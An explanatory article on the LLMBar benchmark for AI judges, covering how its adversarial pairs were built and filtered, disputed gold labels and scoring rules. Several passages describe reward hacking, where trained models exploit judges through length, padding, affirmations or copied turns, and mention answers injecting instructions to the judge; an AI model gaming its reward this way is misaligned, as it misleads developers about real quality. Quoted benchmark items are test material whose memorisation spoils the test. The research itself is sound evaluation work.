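# Testing AI judges of instruction following with pairs in which the wrong answer looks better

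## What a judge benchmark measures and why the wrong answer is made attractive

Developers of language models often use one model to grade another's answers. The grading model, together with its prompt, is called a judge, and it either picks the better of two answers or rates a single one. Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them on answers for which people have already settled the correct verdict. Some tests use pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one because it is longer, more polished or more engaging.

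*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), by Zeng, Yu and colleagues, introduced LLMBar, the prime example of such a test. One of its pairs responds to the question of what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The first answer is, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The second is a paragraph that opens with the date but then says only that Catalonia is in the northeast of Spain, which is true on any date. It then describes the region's language, culture and contribution to the Spanish economy, and closes with the independence movement and the debates around it, but never mentions a referendum. The first answer is right and the second never answers the question, but someone skimming the two could think the second was more helpful.

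### What judges are for

A request for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii has no single correct answer. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, and they track human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks. Human graders do better, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied strong language models as a substitute and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that a thousand comparisons cost 300 dollars from crowdworkers and 12 dollars from a pool of prompted models.

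In the simplest set-up, the prompt contains the instruction and two answers marked (a) and (b), and instructs the model to reply with only one of the labels. Other prompts require reasons first, allow a tie, or have the model score a single answer out of ten. The language model inside a judge is called its base model. Using a different prompt with the same base model makes a different judge, which may reach a different verdict on the same pair.

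Much of what judges do is rank models. Dubois and colleagues, for instance, compute a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. Developers use such rankings to improve their models. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a judge specifically to choose between versions of a model that differed in training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

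Judges also supply the training signal. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge marks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and training adjusts the model to earn higher marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks whose answers no program can verify, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instruction following among the domains where researchers apply it, along with medicine and science. *BiasScope* (2026) notes that developers also use judges to generate and filter training data and to build reward models. A reward model is trained on preference data to score answers, often so that its scores can train other models.

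### When a judge rewards polish

A simple formula in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the danger easy to see. For a prompt x and an answer y, it splits the judge's score J into three parts:

J(x, y) = r(x, y) + B(y) + ε

The judge's score J is the sum of r, how well the answer really does the task; B, everything the judge rewards for bad reasons, such as length or flattery; and ε, which is noise. Training pushes J up without a separate measure of r, so it raises whichever part is easier to raise. When the gains come mostly from B, the result is reward hacking, in which scores improve but answers don't. In this notation B depends only on the answer, not the prompt, so a model can increase it without attending to what the user asked. The sum is a simplification, since the biases are not independent of one another or of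 real quality.

The effect shows most plainly in the length of answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Dubois and colleagues used a very mild form of optimization, drawing sixteen answers to each instruction and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and the average length rose from 278 characters to 570. The longer answers were not necessarily worse, since human graders preferred the selected answers to those of a reference model 51% of the time, up from 44% without selection. But these crowdworkers tended to prefer long answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from longer ones. With stronger optimization, the human win rate stopped rising and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept climbing.

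*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model trained against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, drifted into implausibly long monologues, repeated affirmations and needless clarifying questions, and sometimes copied recent turns of the conversation word for word. Adding a reward term for length produced other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude-4.5-Opus, which the team could not afford to train against. A better judge therefore helps, but the best one available is often not one that a team can run many thousands of times during training. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same split between a training judge and a stronger one, with the model learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

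All of this can happen without training. If a developer builds several versions of a model and keeps the one a judge ranks highest, a judge that overvalues polish will select for polish. Zeng and colleagues describe the risk as advancing "models that excel in mimicking effective assistants" at the expense of models that do what the user wanted.

### Instruction following, surface quality and gold labels

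Zeng and colleagues define instruction following as the ability to parse an open-ended instruction correctly and adhere to its requirements. Surface quality covers tone, length, detail and formatting, which can all be good even when the answer does not do what the instruction asked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists surface features that preference models tend to favour, including length, bulleted lists where prose would serve better, unnecessary technical jargon, and vagueness, as in the Catalonia paragraph, where an answer touches on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about the one the question asks about.

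Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of length with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and pasted the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five points became a list of ten. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current ones. The method is still useful because the researchers knew that the padding added nothing, so a preference for it could only be an error.

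A judge benchmark, also called a meta-evaluation benchmark, has to supply that knowledge through a set of answers with known correct verdicts. Each item in LLMBar consists of an instruction, two answers and a gold label, which is the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct. Researchers show the judge the instruction and both answers but not the label, then count how often the judge's verdict matches the label. A judge that guesses would match it 50% of the time.

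Gold labels based on which answer people prefer can be unreliable, partly because people are open to the same influences as judges. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where visitors vote between two models' answers, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. Even careful readers can't give a meaningful label when both answers follow the instruction equally well. One item in the AlpacaFarm data asks for a single question that requires a yes or no answer. One model answers "Did you have lunch today?" and the other "Did you attend the meeting?" Both are correct, but the human label favours the lunch question. A judge that picks the meeting question therefore loses a point, although neither choice shows how well it judges instruction following.

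Zeng and colleagues threw this item out because its label records a subjective preference. The preference in the Catalonia pair is objective in that anyone who reads the question and knows what happened that day can work out which answer does what the question asks, whatever style they prefer. Zeng and colleagues also discarded an item from another collection in which a user wants help breaking into someone's Facebook account, because both answers decline in nearly identical words but one is still labeled as better.

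Users care about tone and layout, and a judge that ignored them would be a poor guide to what people want. LLMBar allows a judge to consider style, but requires it to put style second when only one of the two answers does the task. The LLMBar paper names factual correctness and the avoidance of toxic content as other qualities that matter but that the benchmark was not built to measure.

### The sets that came before

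Five collections from 2023 are the usual points of comparison. They differ mostly in where the answers came from and who labelled them.

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for research on training methods, and others have reused the human preference data that came out of it as a by-product. Dubois and colleagues had a single fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters write two answers to each of about 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test then chose the answer they preferred.

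MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.

FairEval is smaller, with 80 questions. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that a judge's verdict can flip when the two answers swap order. They compared ChatGPT's answers with those of the open model Vicuna-13B, and three of the researchers labelled each comparison as a win, tie or loss based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

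In *Wider and Deeper LLM Networks are Fairer LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMEval² by sampling 2,553 items from 15 datasets that others had compiled to train reward models. They collected no new votes. The items cover tasks from story writing to programming, and in 482 of them the two answers count as tied.

The fifth is the test set that accompanies the PandaLM judge. It has 999 pairs, written by five models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. Three hired annotators labelled each pair, and the team cut the set from about 2,500 by dropping pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much. Adherence to instructions was one of the criteria, along with conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness and formality.

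In all five, a label records which answer people preferred overall. Instruction following is at most one factor in that preference, so a high score on them is only limited evidence that a judge can tell which answer follows instructions better.

### Setting the two cues against each other

Zeng and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, Princeton and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published LLMBar at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They checked all 419 of its pairs by hand. The natural set contains 100 of these pairs, which they drew from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval² and then filtered and edited until each pair had an objectively better answer. One natural pair asks for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In the better answer, the chicken explores the sections in search of new books, while the worse answer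 makes the sensible prediction that the staff will ask it to leave.

The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the researchers made or chose the wrong answer so that it would tend to have the better surface quality. Such pairs help separate judges that check the instructions from judges that rely on surface quality. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of a collection of ordinary pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 80% without reading the instructions. A judge that reads carefully but makes occasional mistakes might score the same, so their scores wouldn't distinguish them. If the wrong answer is always longer, the careful judge still scores about 80%, but the judge that goes by length scores zero. A score well below 50% therefore suggests that surface quality is misleading the judge.

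Real pairs are less tidy than this. The wrong answer in an adversarial pair often, but not always, looks better, and length is only one of the ways it can appeal. In another pair, the prompt asks for a detailed, concrete plan for a science project that a student could enter in a national competition. The right answer proposes an alternative to plastic water bottles. The wrong answer has a more polished tone and better formatting, but it is a plan for a homemade time machine, and a judge has to notice that nobody can build one. These pairs differ from attacks that insert text aimed at the judge into an answer, such as an instruction to declare that answer the winner.

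## Building the pairs: writing, filtering and labelling

Each LLMBar item has a gold label of 1 or 2, which shows whether the first or second answer is better. In a sample item from the project's documentation, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the task is to give the implied meaning of "She is not what she used to be." The first answer is "She is not as she once was" and the second is "She has changed substantially over time." The label is 2, presumably because the first answer only rephrases the sentence.

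To make the adversarial items, Zeng and colleagues first produced candidate pairs whose wrong answer was likely to look good. They then ran a group of ChatGPT judges on the candidates, kept the pairs those judges tended to get wrong, and reviewed those pairs by hand. The instructions came from three collections that developers use to train models: Alpaca, where an OpenAI model wrote the answers; OpenAssistant, where people wrote them; and ShareGPT, which holds conversations people had with ChatGPT.

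### Four ways to get an attractive wrong answer

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar instruction in the same collection |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a variant of the instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, prompted for an answer that looks right but doesn't help |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

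A good answer to one question is often a bad answer to a slightly different one, and it stays just as fluent. The Neighbor subset exploits this. For each instruction I in a collection D, Zeng and colleagues searched the same collection for a neighbour I′:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning. The embedding model INSTRUCTOR turns each instruction into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in many dimensions, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Instructions with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The argmax picks the instruction with the highest score, after the threshold ε excludes any that score too high. If ε were 0.9 and the three nearest instructions scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.70, the search would return the one at 0.88. Without the threshold, the search would often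 return a paraphrase of I, and a good answer to that paraphrase would also be correct for I.

The right answer is a response to I from a small LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The wrong answer is the one the collection already holds for I′, and it comes from a stronger source: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for Alpaca, people for OpenAssistant and ChatGPT for ShareGPT. If one model had written both answers, they would be about equally fluent, and a judge that went by fluency alone would be guessing. Because the right answer comes from the weaker source, the wrong one tends to be more fluent, and such a judge tends to choose it.

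The drawback is that the weaker model makes mistakes. One Alpaca instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. The weaker model answered the first with "144", but the correct answer is 96, because a cube has six faces and each has an area of 4 × 4 = 16. The stored answer to the second explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s², where s is the side length. It never gives a number, so it doesn't answer the first instruction either. The pair had already passed the ChatGPT filter when the researchers noticed the error and changed 144 to 96 by hand. In the finished item, the bare number 96 is the correct answer and the explanation with the formula is the wrong one.

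A search can only find neighbours that somebody has already written. For GPTInst, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write them instead. They prompted it for a new instruction that was closely related to the original but different from it. The correct answer to the new instruction had to be as similar as possible to the correct answer to the original, but still wrong for the original. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction, and its answer became the wrong one in the pair. The team also tried using ChatGPT to write the new instructions, but it failed in almost every case.

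One original instruction asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means, and GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". The right answer says the original phrase means dealing with small, simple tasks before large ones. The wrong answer clearly and accurately explains the much more familiar idiom "bigger fish to fry", which means having more important things to do. A judge that skims could miss the error because the definition is correct and the idiom differs from the phrase in the question by only one word.

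GPT-4 made most of its changes by swapping a phrase for a related one. A puzzle about someone who was twice as old as their sister became one about someone half as old as their brother, and "what can you do for me?" became "what can't you do for me?" As a result, the pairs are less varied than those in Neighbor. Some swaps also change the instruction so little that a good answer to the new version would serve almost as well for the original. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse when they perceive their actions as immoral into one about why they feel guilt when they believe their behaviour is unethical.

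For GPTOut, GPT-4 received only the original instruction, without a neighbour, and a prompt to write an answer that resembled a correct one as closely as possible but was of no real help. These demands conflict, because making an answer more convincing usually also makes it more correct. In most cases GPT-4 either answered correctly or wrote something that nobody would take for an answer. When the instruction was to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, GPT-4 replied that the number 4 was "playing a game of hide and seek in the fraction", and the researchers discarded the pair. The method produced only 47 pairs.

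Zeng and colleagues caution that judges built on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers, but they did not test this. These judges could also be at a disadvantage, because judges tend to prefer text that their own base model produced.

The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves, borrowing ideas from the first three methods. The Catalonia question and the time-machine project are both in this subset.

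*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which compares several hundred judges on four collections, reports that answers average 112 words in the adversarial set and 57 in the natural set, although the adversarial instructions are only half as long. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the right or the wrong ones are longer.

### Keeping the pairs that ChatGPT gets wrong

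A candidate pair may not mislead anyone. To find pairs that did mislead judges, Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm on every candidate in both orders of presentation, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair if five or more verdicts matched the expected label, so pairs with a four-to-four split stayed in.

Under this rule, at most four of the eight verdicts on each surviving pair are correct. The four filtering judges together must therefore average 50% or less on the surviving pairs, whatever their ability. One judge could still score above 50% if the others scored lower.

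The ceiling applies only to the verdicts that the researchers used for filtering. A judge that is right 80% of the time on every pair, with purely random errors, would get four or fewer of eight independent verdicts right on about 6% of pairs. The filter would keep those pairs, and the recorded verdicts on them would be only 47% correct. But if the researchers ran the judge on them again, it would be right 80% of the time, because those pairs are no harder than the rest. So filtering lowers scores in a later test only if the judges keep making the same mistakes.

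ChatGPT's mistakes persisted. Zeng and colleagues later tested ChatGPT judges on pairwise comparison under nine different prompts, and every judge averaged below 50% on the adversarial set. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer ChatGPT model from 2024, which was right on 82.5% of the natural pairs and 36.4% of the adversarial ones. The weakness is real, but the scores exaggerate its size. The researchers chose the adversarial pairs because ChatGPT failed on them, so the 36.4% is not an estimate of how often polish misleads it in general. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT than for other models.

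Models that took no part in the filtering give a better measure of how hard the adversarial pairs are. In the results of Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-70B scored 80% on the natural pairs and 32.4% on the adversarial ones, where several other weak models from outside OpenAI also scored below 50%. The filter can't have lowered these scores directly, but it may have done so indirectly. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some of ChatGPT's blind spots, and pairs that exploit a shared blind spot pass the filter just as easily as others. Comparisons between model families on LLMBar are therefore somewhat biased against ChatGPT and, to an unknown degree, against models that resemble it.

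The filter also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates have the wrong expected label, and that the filtering judges as a group pick the truly better answer 80% of the time. Of the 950 correctly labelled candidates, the judges get 20% wrong, so 190 survive. Of the 50 wrongly labelled ones, the judges disagree with the label 80% of the time, so 40 survive. The error rate rises from 5% before the filter to 17% after it. These figures are invented, but the rate would rise with any judges that are right more often than wrong, because the filter treats a correct judgement as a mistake when the label is wrong, and so keeps the pair. The cube pair may have survived in this way, since it was reasonable for the ChatGPT judges to prefer the formula to the number 144.

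### Checking by hand, and the natural set

Because of this, the quality of the labels depends heavily on hand checking. The researchers examined every surviving pair, dropped those where the answer to the neighbouring instruction also worked for the original, and repaired others, as they did with the cube. After these repairs, the 50% ceiling is no longer guaranteed. The filtering judges assessed the version of the cube pair with 144 in it, and Zeng and colleagues mention no second round of filtering after the edits, so some of the final pairs may be easier than the ones ChatGPT got wrong.

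Zeng and colleagues drew the natural pairs at random from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval² and checked them by hand, but did not apply an adversarial filter. If neither answer was objectively better or the existing label was wrong, they changed the item, or discarded it if no simple change would fix it.

Repairing an item could mean changing both the instruction and the winning answer, as in one example from AlpacaFarm. The instruction was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The first answer was "The trees were not covered with snow" and the second was "The snow was covered with trees." The crowdworker had preferred the second. But "invert" could mean either negating the sentence or changing its word order, and each answer makes sense on one reading. So the researchers rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, which changes the order of the words and keeps the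 meaning. Neither answer was then right, since the first reverses the meaning and the second swaps the snow with the trees. They replaced the second answer with "Covered with snow were the trees." The label still favours the second answer.

A score on the natural set is better read as a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs that have a clear answer. Zeng and colleagues present the set as a measure of how judges perform on a real-world distribution, but the name "natural" is somewhat generous, because real-world comparisons would include many ambiguous instructions and near-ties, which the hand checking removed. Zeng and colleagues themselves say that the set's items are of a quality that earlier collections lack.

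### How often two experts agreed

To test whether the labels were as objective as intended, Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not worked on the curation and did not know the labels. Both chose the answer that they thought better followed the instruction. They agreed on 18 of the 20 natural pairs and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall.

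These samples are small. The Wilson method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a range for the true agreement rate of about 86% to 98% for 57 out of 60, and about 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. These ranges overlap so much that there is no reason to think, from this sample, that experts agree more on the adversarial pairs than on the natural ones.

Agreement was still much higher than in earlier collections. Zeng and colleagues cite 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench. The second comparison is a little unfair to MT-Bench, because Zheng and colleagues counted a tie as a third possible verdict. When they left out ties, agreement was 81%, the figure Liu and colleagues also quote. LLMBar doesn't allow ties, so its 94% should be compared with the 81%.

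Agreement between two people is different from accuracy against the gold label, and Zeng and colleagues report only agreement for LLMBar. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), which uses LLMBar to test judges that work from checklists, nevertheless takes the agreement rate of over 90% as showing that the data are reliable.

The two are linked if one assumes that both experts are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. Let a be the probability that an expert picks the answer with the gold label. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, and since there are only two answers to choose from, two wrong verdicts always coincide:

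agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the agreement is 0.95, a is 0.974, so each expert would match the gold label about 97% of the time. Applying the same formula to the interval of 86% to 98% gives an accuracy between about 93% and 99%. Zeng and colleagues compare their best judge's accuracy of 82.8% on the adversarial pairs with the experts' 95% agreement, but the comparable human figure would be nearer 97%.

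The equation has a second solution, a = 0.026, because two people who nearly always chose the answer that the benchmark counts as wrong would also agree 95% of the time. This is very implausible for the LLMBar experts, but it shows that a count of agreements doesn't indicate which answer the experts agreed on.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because the wrong answers are meant to mislead, and one that misleads one expert is more likely to mislead the other. Suppose the wrong answer misled both experts on 5% of the pairs, exactly one expert on another 5%, and neither on the remaining 90%. The experts would agree on 95% of the pairs, as before, but each would be right on only 92.5% on average. The same arithmetic applies if the labels are wrong rather than the experts. Both experts were also among the paper's authors, so they shared a definition of instruction following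 that outside readers might apply differently.

### Labels that a reader might dispute

One GPTOut pair has the instruction "Make up a nickname for me." The answer labelled right asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves, because most nicknames relate to a person's life or personality. The answer labelled wrong is "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'." Zeng and colleagues argue that asking for more information follows the instruction better, because a nickname is normally informal, often humorous and somehow connected to the person, and nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real one.

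This label can fairly be disputed. The instruction was to make something up, which needs no facts about the user, and the first answer doesn't contain a nickname at all. Only the second answer does what the instruction literally asks, however badly, and its joke is arguably the kind of humour people expect from nicknames. The label is still defensible because most users would probably find the first answer more useful, but that is a guess about what would satisfy them. This makes the pair more like the lunch-or-meeting item, which Zeng and colleagues threw out as subjective, than the Catalonia question.

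The time-machine pair is easier to defend. The student needs a project to enter in a competition, and a plan that nobody can carry out fails that purpose even if it is detailed and well formatted. The instruction never explicitly asks for a feasible project, but "concrete plan" comes close. The main problem with this pair is that a judge that gets it wrong may have understood the instruction but failed to apply its knowledge of physics. LLMBar was not built to test factual correctness, yet several of its pairs depend on it. For example, the cube answer had to change from 144 to 96 because an arithmetic error counts as a failure to do the task.

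A third example, one of the GPTOut pairs printed in the paper, has a label that is harder to defend as objective than the other two. The instruction gives the numbers 1 to 8 and requests a sentence that reflects their order. The right answer lists the numbers and says that they "were counted in ascending order". The wrong answer says that they run from smallest to largest, but doesn't list them. Zeng and colleagues hold that the wrong answer doesn't fully answer the instruction. But it does reflect the order, and the instruction doesn't require the sentence to contain the numbers.

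Nobody seems to have published a complete relabelling of LLMBar. The closest work is *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which audited LLMBar examples that appear in *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test for reward models. RewardBench includes all five LLMBar subsets at their original sizes in its section of hard chat questions, so any error in the LLMBar labels carried over into RewardBench scores.

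Land and Bikel ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the label. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It describes the probability P that a model of ability θ matches the label on an item by a curve:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the label with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. On a normal item d is close to 1, since a strong enough model should get it right. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted the models' verdicts better.

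Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It made these judgements after considering other models' arguments on both sides, so the percentages are not independent of strong models' judgements. Land and Bikel also checked the items with the clearest signal by hand. In the LLMBar subsets, 4.0% to 6.7% of pairs were flagged, or roughly twenty pairs in all. Of a group of 45 MT-Bench pairs in the same section, 17.8% were flagged.

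Land and Bikel discuss two LLMBar pairs in detail, one of them from Neighbor. In that pair, the user asks why their 3D prints keep coming off the printing surface before they are finished, and how to prevent it. The answer with the gold label has almost no content. It attributes the problem to a surface that isn't smooth enough and recommends a smooth one, then treats material and temperature the same way. The answer labelled wrong diagnoses warping and suggests a glue stick, a hotter printing bed, slower printing and levelling the bed. Land and Bikel think the neighbouring instruction probably asked about warping. Warping is one reason prints come loose, so the advice fits both questions. They judge the label to be wrong, and they seem to be right. The label came from the construction rule, under which any answer to the neighbouring instruction counts as wrong, and the hand check missed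 this exception.

The other pair, from GPTInst, asks for a creative slogan for a typical environmental NGO. The answer labelled right is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" and the one labelled wrong is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Land and Bikel classify the choice as a matter of taste. There is some reason to prefer the first slogan, because the second suits a wildlife charity better than a typical environmental group. But if the user cares most about creativity, there is a stronger case for the second.

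Land and Bikel describe their flags as a queue for human review. Their method can raise false alarms on items where weak models guess and strong ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, which is the kind of answer an adversarial pair is meant to contain. It also raises no flag when strong models agree with a wrong label. The method and the adversarial filter both rely on models disagreeing with the label, but Zeng and colleagues took that disagreement as a sign of a good test item, while Land and Bikel take it as a sign of a bad label. Which interpretation is right depends on how good the disagreeing models are, and only a person who examines the pair can settle it.

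If about 5% of the labels are wrong or arbitrary, a judge with perfect judgement would score about 95% to 98%, depending on how many of the arbitrary labels it happened to match. This hardly affects a comparison between a judge at 60% and one at 80%, but a difference between two judges in the upper nineties is weak evidence of which is better. A score very close to 100% would be suspicious, since the judge would have to agree with the errors. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the probable errors in the preference benchmarks, against 38% for comparable reward models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they could not check because they had no access to the training data.

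### Extra sets with controlled labels

Zeng and colleagues also built five small sets of pairs, separate from the 419. Three test an unusual kind of instruction, and the other two serve as controls. In most of these pairs, a rule or a calculation determines the label, which leaves less room for dispute.

The Constraint set has 89 pairs, in which the instruction includes a rule about wording, such as using exactly 23 words, ending on the word "consequence" or avoiding the letter "f". To make each pair, the researchers started with two existing answers to the same ordinary instruction, a weak one from the small LLaMA model and a better one from the original collection. A program then searched through nine types of rule for one that the weak answer satisfied and the better answer broke. The researchers added this rule to the instruction, along with a statement that it takes priority over everything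 else, including factual accuracy and helpfulness. This makes the weaker answer the right one, which anyone can confirm by counting words or letters. Such rules are hard for judges, and GPT-4 with the best of the prompts was right only slightly more than half the time.

For the Negation set, GPT-4 wrote an unhelpful answer to go with a helpful one, as in GPTOut. The researchers then prefixed the instruction with a request for an unhelpful response, which makes the unhelpful answer the right one. These pairs went through the ChatGPT filter and a hand check. A companion set called Normal contains the same pairs of answers with the prefix removed and the label reversed. A judge that overlooks the prefix will do well on Normal and badly on Negation, so the difference between a judge's two scores shows how much it takes the prefix into account.

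The last two sets consist of additions of two-digit numbers. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and we carry at nine instead of ten. To add 75 and 48 in base 9, we first add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so the result is 134. Adding in base 10 would give 123. In the Base-9 set, the right answer works through the addition correctly, while the wrong one is presented as base-9 addition but carries as in base 10. The Base-10 set has the same problems in base 10, so the ordinary working is correct.

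A judge that can solve problems like these needs no skill at judging, because it can work out the result and look for the answer that contains it. Zeng and colleagues therefore chose addition problems that GPT-4 solved after seeing sixteen worked examples but got wrong after seeing four or fewer. GPT-4 did not see these examples when it acted as judge, so it could not rely on its own result. It could still check the working one column at a time, which the researchers assumed was easier than doing the whole sum.

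## Running a judge on the pairs: scoring rules and results from 2023 to 2026

To test a judge on LLMBar, researchers send it every pair twice, swapping the two answers the second time, and compare both verdicts with the gold label. The swap is needed because many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Zeng and colleagues also minimised randomness in the models' replies, so if a verdict changes between the two runs, the swap is probably the cause. Teams that leave some randomness in need to know how often a verdict changes even when the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compares 21 judges, describes three to five separate runs of each item in both orders. The team turned caching off for these runs because a stored reply would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

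### What two verdicts per pair can show

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the right answer twice on 60 pairs, once on 30, and neither time on 10. That makes 150 right verdicts out of 200, so its accuracy is 75%. Its positional agreement is 70%, because it picks the same answer twice on the 60 pairs it gets right and the 10 it gets wrong. A stricter rule gives credit for a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, which gives this judge a score of 60%.

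Let R be the share of pairs that are right in both orders, S the share that are right in only one, and W the share that are wrong in both. Then:

accuracy = R + S/2

positional agreement = R + W = 1 − S

strict accuracy = R = accuracy − (1 − agreement)/2

Readers can use the last line to calculate strict accuracy when a paper publishes only accuracy and agreement. In the example, it gives 0.75 − 0.30/2 = 0.60.

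A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one order on every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its agreement is 0%. A judge that tosses a coin each time also has an accuracy of 50%, but its agreement is 50%, so you can tell the two apart by their agreement. Real judges sometimes behave like the first. When Zeng and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the two-digit additions in LLMBar's extra sets, using the plain prompt with a few rules added, its accuracy was exactly 50% and its agreement was 0%, because it chose the same position in both orders of every pair.

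A judge that always picks the same position can score above 50% if it sees each pair in only one order. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a judge that chose the first answer every time and scored 58.1%, because the first answer was correct in 58.1% of the benchmark's pairs. *Reliability without Validity* notes that the correct answer always comes first in RewardBench, so the same judge would get a perfect score there unless someone shuffled or swapped the pairs.

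Another method is to ask once per pair, with the order chosen at random. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) did this for the judges added to LLMBar's original ones, which halved the number of queries. The score is the same on average as with both orders, but it is noisier, and the method does not measure agreement between the two orders. In the example, the 30 pairs that depend on the order become 30 coin tosses, so the judge's score on the same 100 pairs would usually fall between 70% and 80%, depending only on which orders were drawn.

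### Which average

GPT-4 with the plain prompt scored 64.2% on Neighbor, 76.6% on both GPTInst and GPTOut, and 75.0% on Manual. Zeng and colleagues give its score on the adversarial set as 73.1%, which is the simple mean of those four numbers. Neighbor contains 134 of the 319 adversarial pairs, or 42%, but it has only a quarter of the weight in this mean. A single Manual pair counts almost three times as much as a single Neighbor pair. Weighting the subsets by their size gives a lower score:

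(134 × 64.2 + 92 × 76.6 + 47 × 76.6 + 46 × 75.0) / 319 = 71.2

The gap is wider for ChatGPT, which had its lowest score, 17.9%, on Neighbor, the largest subset. Its adversarial score drops from 32.0% to 27.7% when every pair counts equally.

Both averages are legitimate. The simple mean gives equal weight to the four ways of producing an attractive wrong answer, while the weighted mean is the share of pairs that the judge gets right. Other researchers pool all 419 pairs, including the natural ones, which gives GPT-4 a score of 76.5%. Zeng and colleagues report an overall score of 77.2%, the simple mean of all five subsets. A score labelled only "GPT-4 on LLMBar" could be any of these four numbers. The lowest and highest differ by six points, which is more than many of the improvements that papers report.

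### Ties and unreadable replies

The plain prompt forbids ties, but a judge that rates the two answers separately can still give them equal scores. Zeng and colleagues tried this with scores from 0 to 9, and ChatGPT gave both answers the same score on 41% to 54% of pairs, depending on the subset. With rules added to the prompt, the rate reached 62% on one subset. They then focused on GPT-4 and counted each of its ties as half right. Its adversarial score was 74.0%, close to its 73.1% from direct comparison. But it tied on 23% of the pairs and would have scored about 62% if ties had counted as wrong.

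Whether a tie should earn half a point depends on how the judge will be used. A tie does little harm when models are being ranked over hundreds of prompts, because it favours neither side, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one of two answers to show a user.

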